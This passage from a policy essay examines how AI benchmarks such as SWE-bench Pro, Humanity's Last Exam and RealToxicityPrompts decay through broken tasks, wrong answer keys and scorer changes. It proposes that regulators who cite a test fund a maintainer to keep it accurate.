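The replacement OpenAI recommended, SWE-bench Pro, did not last long either. The best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 to be broken, while human engineers judged that 249 were. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and had withdrawn its recommendation by early July,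 less than five months after making it.

This second audit found that some tests in SWE-bench Pro accepted incomplete work. The first audit was likely to miss this because OpenAI had concentrated on tasks a model had failed, looking for tests that rejected good work. If only 70 per cent of the tasks were sound, at least 10 points of the 80.3 per cent score came from broken tasks.

### Humanity's Last Exam

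*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of difficult academic knowledge that was intended to be the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The best model at the time scored 8 per cent on the full set of questions. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools. The early models did not have tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, in under two years models have gone from failing nearly all the questions to answering most of them correctly. The test is approaching saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them.

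According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the test's makers paid a bounty for error reports until 21 March 2025, removed the errors people had correctly flagged, and finalized the set at 2,500 questions on 3 April.

In July, the research non-profit FutureHouse used an AI agent to compare the chemistry and biology answers with published research, and had experts check a sample. It concluded that about 30 per cent of the answers to text-only questions in those subjects could be wrong. The makers partly replicated this finding, according to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*. In the makers' review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18 per cent of the answers.

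The makers' selection method probably contributed. They accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong, and a model will nearly always be marked wrong when the official answer is itself wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and models can answer 80 per cent of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5 per cent to 21 per cent. Human reviewers then have to find the mistakes, in subjects that few people know well enough to check.

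FutureHouse could publish its criticism, but only the makers could change the test. They kept the original questions, which lets researchers compare new scores with old ones, and started a second version, HLE-Rolling. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the makers correct this version using feedback from outside experts and have replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a hidden set. HLE-Rolling is meant to give researchers an alternative when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", where wrong answers and other flaws in the test prevent further meaningful gains.

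The makers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68 per cent on it in October 2026.

Keeping several versions is a sensible compromise for research. But a law that required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 70 per cent on "Humanity's Last Exam" would have to specify the version, because the same model could score above 70 per cent on one and below that on another.

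### RealToxicityPrompts

RealToxicityPrompts tests how a model continues the beginnings of sentences taken from the web. Google's Perspective service rates each continuation for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompts have stayed the same since 2020, but Google has retrained the service, often without telling users.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) revealed the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by sending old text back to Perspective for new ratings. The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored text that 37 models had written for HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th place to 23rd. The share of its output that Perspective rated toxic fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent, although the output had not changed. Under a 10 per cent limit,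 the model would have gone from failing to passing.

More than two years had passed since the original ratings. Pozzobon and colleagues could recommend better practice, but only Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, could label the versions or keep an old one running.

Jigsaw will close Perspective API on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to another one. Many researchers will need a replacement. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

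An archive holds Perspective's ratings for 5.9 million pieces of text. It will help researchers check old results, but it can't be used to rate what a new model writes. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. A test that replaces Perspective with Detoxify is in effect a new test, even if it keeps the old name.

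Jigsaw had offered Perspective free since 2017 and had no obligation to continue. Perspective's faults are also a good reason to replace it. In one study, it gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97. But if a regulator had written RealToxicityPrompts, which relies on Perspective, into a rule, one company's decision about its products would have left that rule without a working test.

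### Why repairs are hard to pay for

*The Benchmark Ceiling*, which predicts that questions will cost ever more as models improve and fewer people can write them, expresses a question's usefulness as

φ(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here *θ* is the question's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best models. φ is largest when *θ* and *c* match. *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. A question whose difficulty matches the models' ability loses 80 per cent of its value if *z* reaches 0.8.

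Even the first set of questions is expensive. Epoch AI reports that contributors to Humanity's Last Exam competed for a prize pool of $500,000. That is $200 for each of the 2,500 questions, not counting unpaid work or the cost of correcting mistakes. OpenAI's first coding audit needed at least 828 separate reviews, six for each of 138 tasks. If each review took an hour and cost $100, OpenAI would have spent more than $80,000 to check just over a quarter of one test.

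AI is making faults in tests easier to find. OpenAI says models can now inspect instructions, test code and failed attempts at a scale that used to be impractical. AI probably helps less with writing new questions, because someone still has to know the answers to questions that the best models get wrong.

Researchers also get more credit for creating a test than for repairing one. A new benchmark can become a conference paper that others cite for years, while a correction to an answer key is usually just recorded in a change log. Hartmann and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to build shared moderation tools stalled because the field treats such work as a service, not as research. Grants also tend to end long before a tool stops needing maintenance.

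Yu and colleagues suggest that safety benchmarks accept new attacks from outside testers, record which version includes each one, and credit the people who found them. Credit could attract volunteers to public tests, but it is a weaker incentive for people who write secret questions, since they can't show their work to anyone. A secret test will therefore usually need paid staff.

### Open questions and hidden ones

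Outsiders could check Humanity's Last Exam because its questions and answers were public. But publication helped contaminate SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks came from public software projects. Test makers therefore have to choose between making mistakes easier to find and making answers harder to memorise.

Scale AI withholds DualChem's data. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that holding back the data makes it possible to trust the results. He is right about overfitting, but secrecy doesn't correct wrong answers, and Humanity's Last Exam contained some despite expert review. If 18 per cent of DualChem's 600 answers were also wrong, a developer disputing its score could not identify the 108 questions affected. The real rate may be far lower, but outsiders can't check it.

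Some questions are also dangerous to publish, such as those in a test of hacking ability like the US government's classified benchmark. Reliable answers about why virus experiments fail would likewise help the novices whom the invented virology test was meant to stop troubleshoot their work.

Keeping test questions secret becomes less effective as the test is used. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers, and the developer could keep a copy unless a contract or technical safeguard prevents it. The evaluator can still withhold the answers, as Epoch AI does for 50 FrontierMath problems.

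*The Benchmark Ceiling* proposes hiding the questions but publishing the procedure. Outsiders would know who wrote the questions, how reviewers checked them and how the maker calculates a score. For dangerous subjects, this is a much better default than full publication or full secrecy, but it needs to be combined with other methods.

| Method | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions with outside reviewers | Reviewers can find wrong answers without publishing them | Somebody has to choose the reviewers and, for dangerous subjects, clear them |
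| Rotating questions | Leaked questions drop out, and the maker can publish the harmless ones | Scores from different rounds may not be comparable |
| Published procedure with hidden questions | Critics can challenge the choice of tasks, scoring method and threshold | Critics can't see a wrong answer |
| A channel for reporting flaws | It is cheap and draws on many people's knowledge | People mostly report the errors that hurt them |

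Reviewers can estimate a hidden test's error rate from a random sample of its questions. Suppose independent chemists checked a random 60 of DualChem's 600 questions and found no errors. The public could then be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 5 per cent of the answers were wrong. If they found six errors, the estimated rate would be 10 per cent, and Scale would have good reason to check the rest.

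NIST's program for grading models on hidden data starts with image analysis in fields such as quantum science, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026). It won't yet help anyone check a test of dangerous abilities.

Rotating a test's questions can make a fixed threshold unreliable. Suppose the virology test gets a new, slightly harder set of questions, and every model scores five points lower. A model that used to score 43 now scores 38, which is below the threshold of 40, although it is no less dangerous. Exam boards handle this by repeating some old questions in each new exam and using them to adjust the scores. AI test developers could do the same, as long as the repeated questions had not leaked.

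A channel for reporting errors is easy to set up, but it will produce biased corrections if the test measures dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model is close to the virology threshold will readily report errors in the answer key that raised its score, but has no reason to report those that lowered it. Random checks by outsiders would catch both kinds of error.

### What the official guidance covers

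NIST has not filled this gap. Its voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, still appeared to be a draft in early December, eight months after the comment period closed.

NIST's draft has three parts, which cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. An evaluator who follows its advice may well notice a faulty question, but the draft can't oblige the test's maker to correct it.

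The July international guide from NAAIMES (2026), the network of government testing bodies, has a similar gap. It excludes how evaluators should build their own tests and how to interpret results. For the extra difficulties of testing agents, it refers readers to several other documents, including NIST's unfinished one.

### A duty to maintain

A legislature or regulator that puts a test into a rule should also make somebody responsible for its upkeep. That duty would need at least the following parts:

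- **A maintainer with secure funding.** The rule would name the maintainer and fund it for as long as the test is in use. A developer whose models take the test should not have this job.
- **Fixed versions.** The rule would cite one version of the questions, answers and scoring software. Whenever the software changed, the maintainer would rescore a fixed set of old responses, much as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for benchmarks that use Perspective.
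- **Deadlines for error reports.** The maintainer might have 30 days to reply, and would publish its decision unless that revealed something dangerous. A different body would hear appeals.
- **Random checks.** Outside reviewers would examine a sample of questions every six months and publish the estimated error rate.
- **Conditions for replacement.** The maintainer would have to replace questions that had leaked. It would replace the whole test when the best models came close to the highest score that its flaws allow.
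- **A plan for handover.** Any company that supplied part of the test would deposit its software and documents with another body and give a year's notice before withdrawing. Meta did something similar in 2022, when it transferred the testing platform Dynabench to the consortium MLCommons.

The regulator would also have to decide what happens while a test can't be used. Letting the rule lapse would allow developers to benefit from a broken test, but restricting every new model would penalize companies for a fault they hadn't caused. A reasonable compromise would be to leave existing decisions in place and require the same safeguards for each new model as for the most similar model already tested. A model much more capable than any before it would need a separate assessment.

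Corrections should apply to past decisions too. In the virology example, correcting the answers moved a model over the threshold under either wording of the rule. If the maintainer had corrected the answers but left the old decision in place, the correction would not have protected anyone.

Replacing and checking questions would be a modest cost for a regulator. For a test with 600 questions, replacing 200 a year at $1,000 each would cost $200,000. If three experts each spent two hours per question checking a sample of 60, twice a year, at $150 an hour, the checks would add $108,000. Questions hard enough for the newest models could cost several times as much. But a regulator that can't afford this should not make the test part of a rule, because within a year or two it could be enforcing the test's mistakes.
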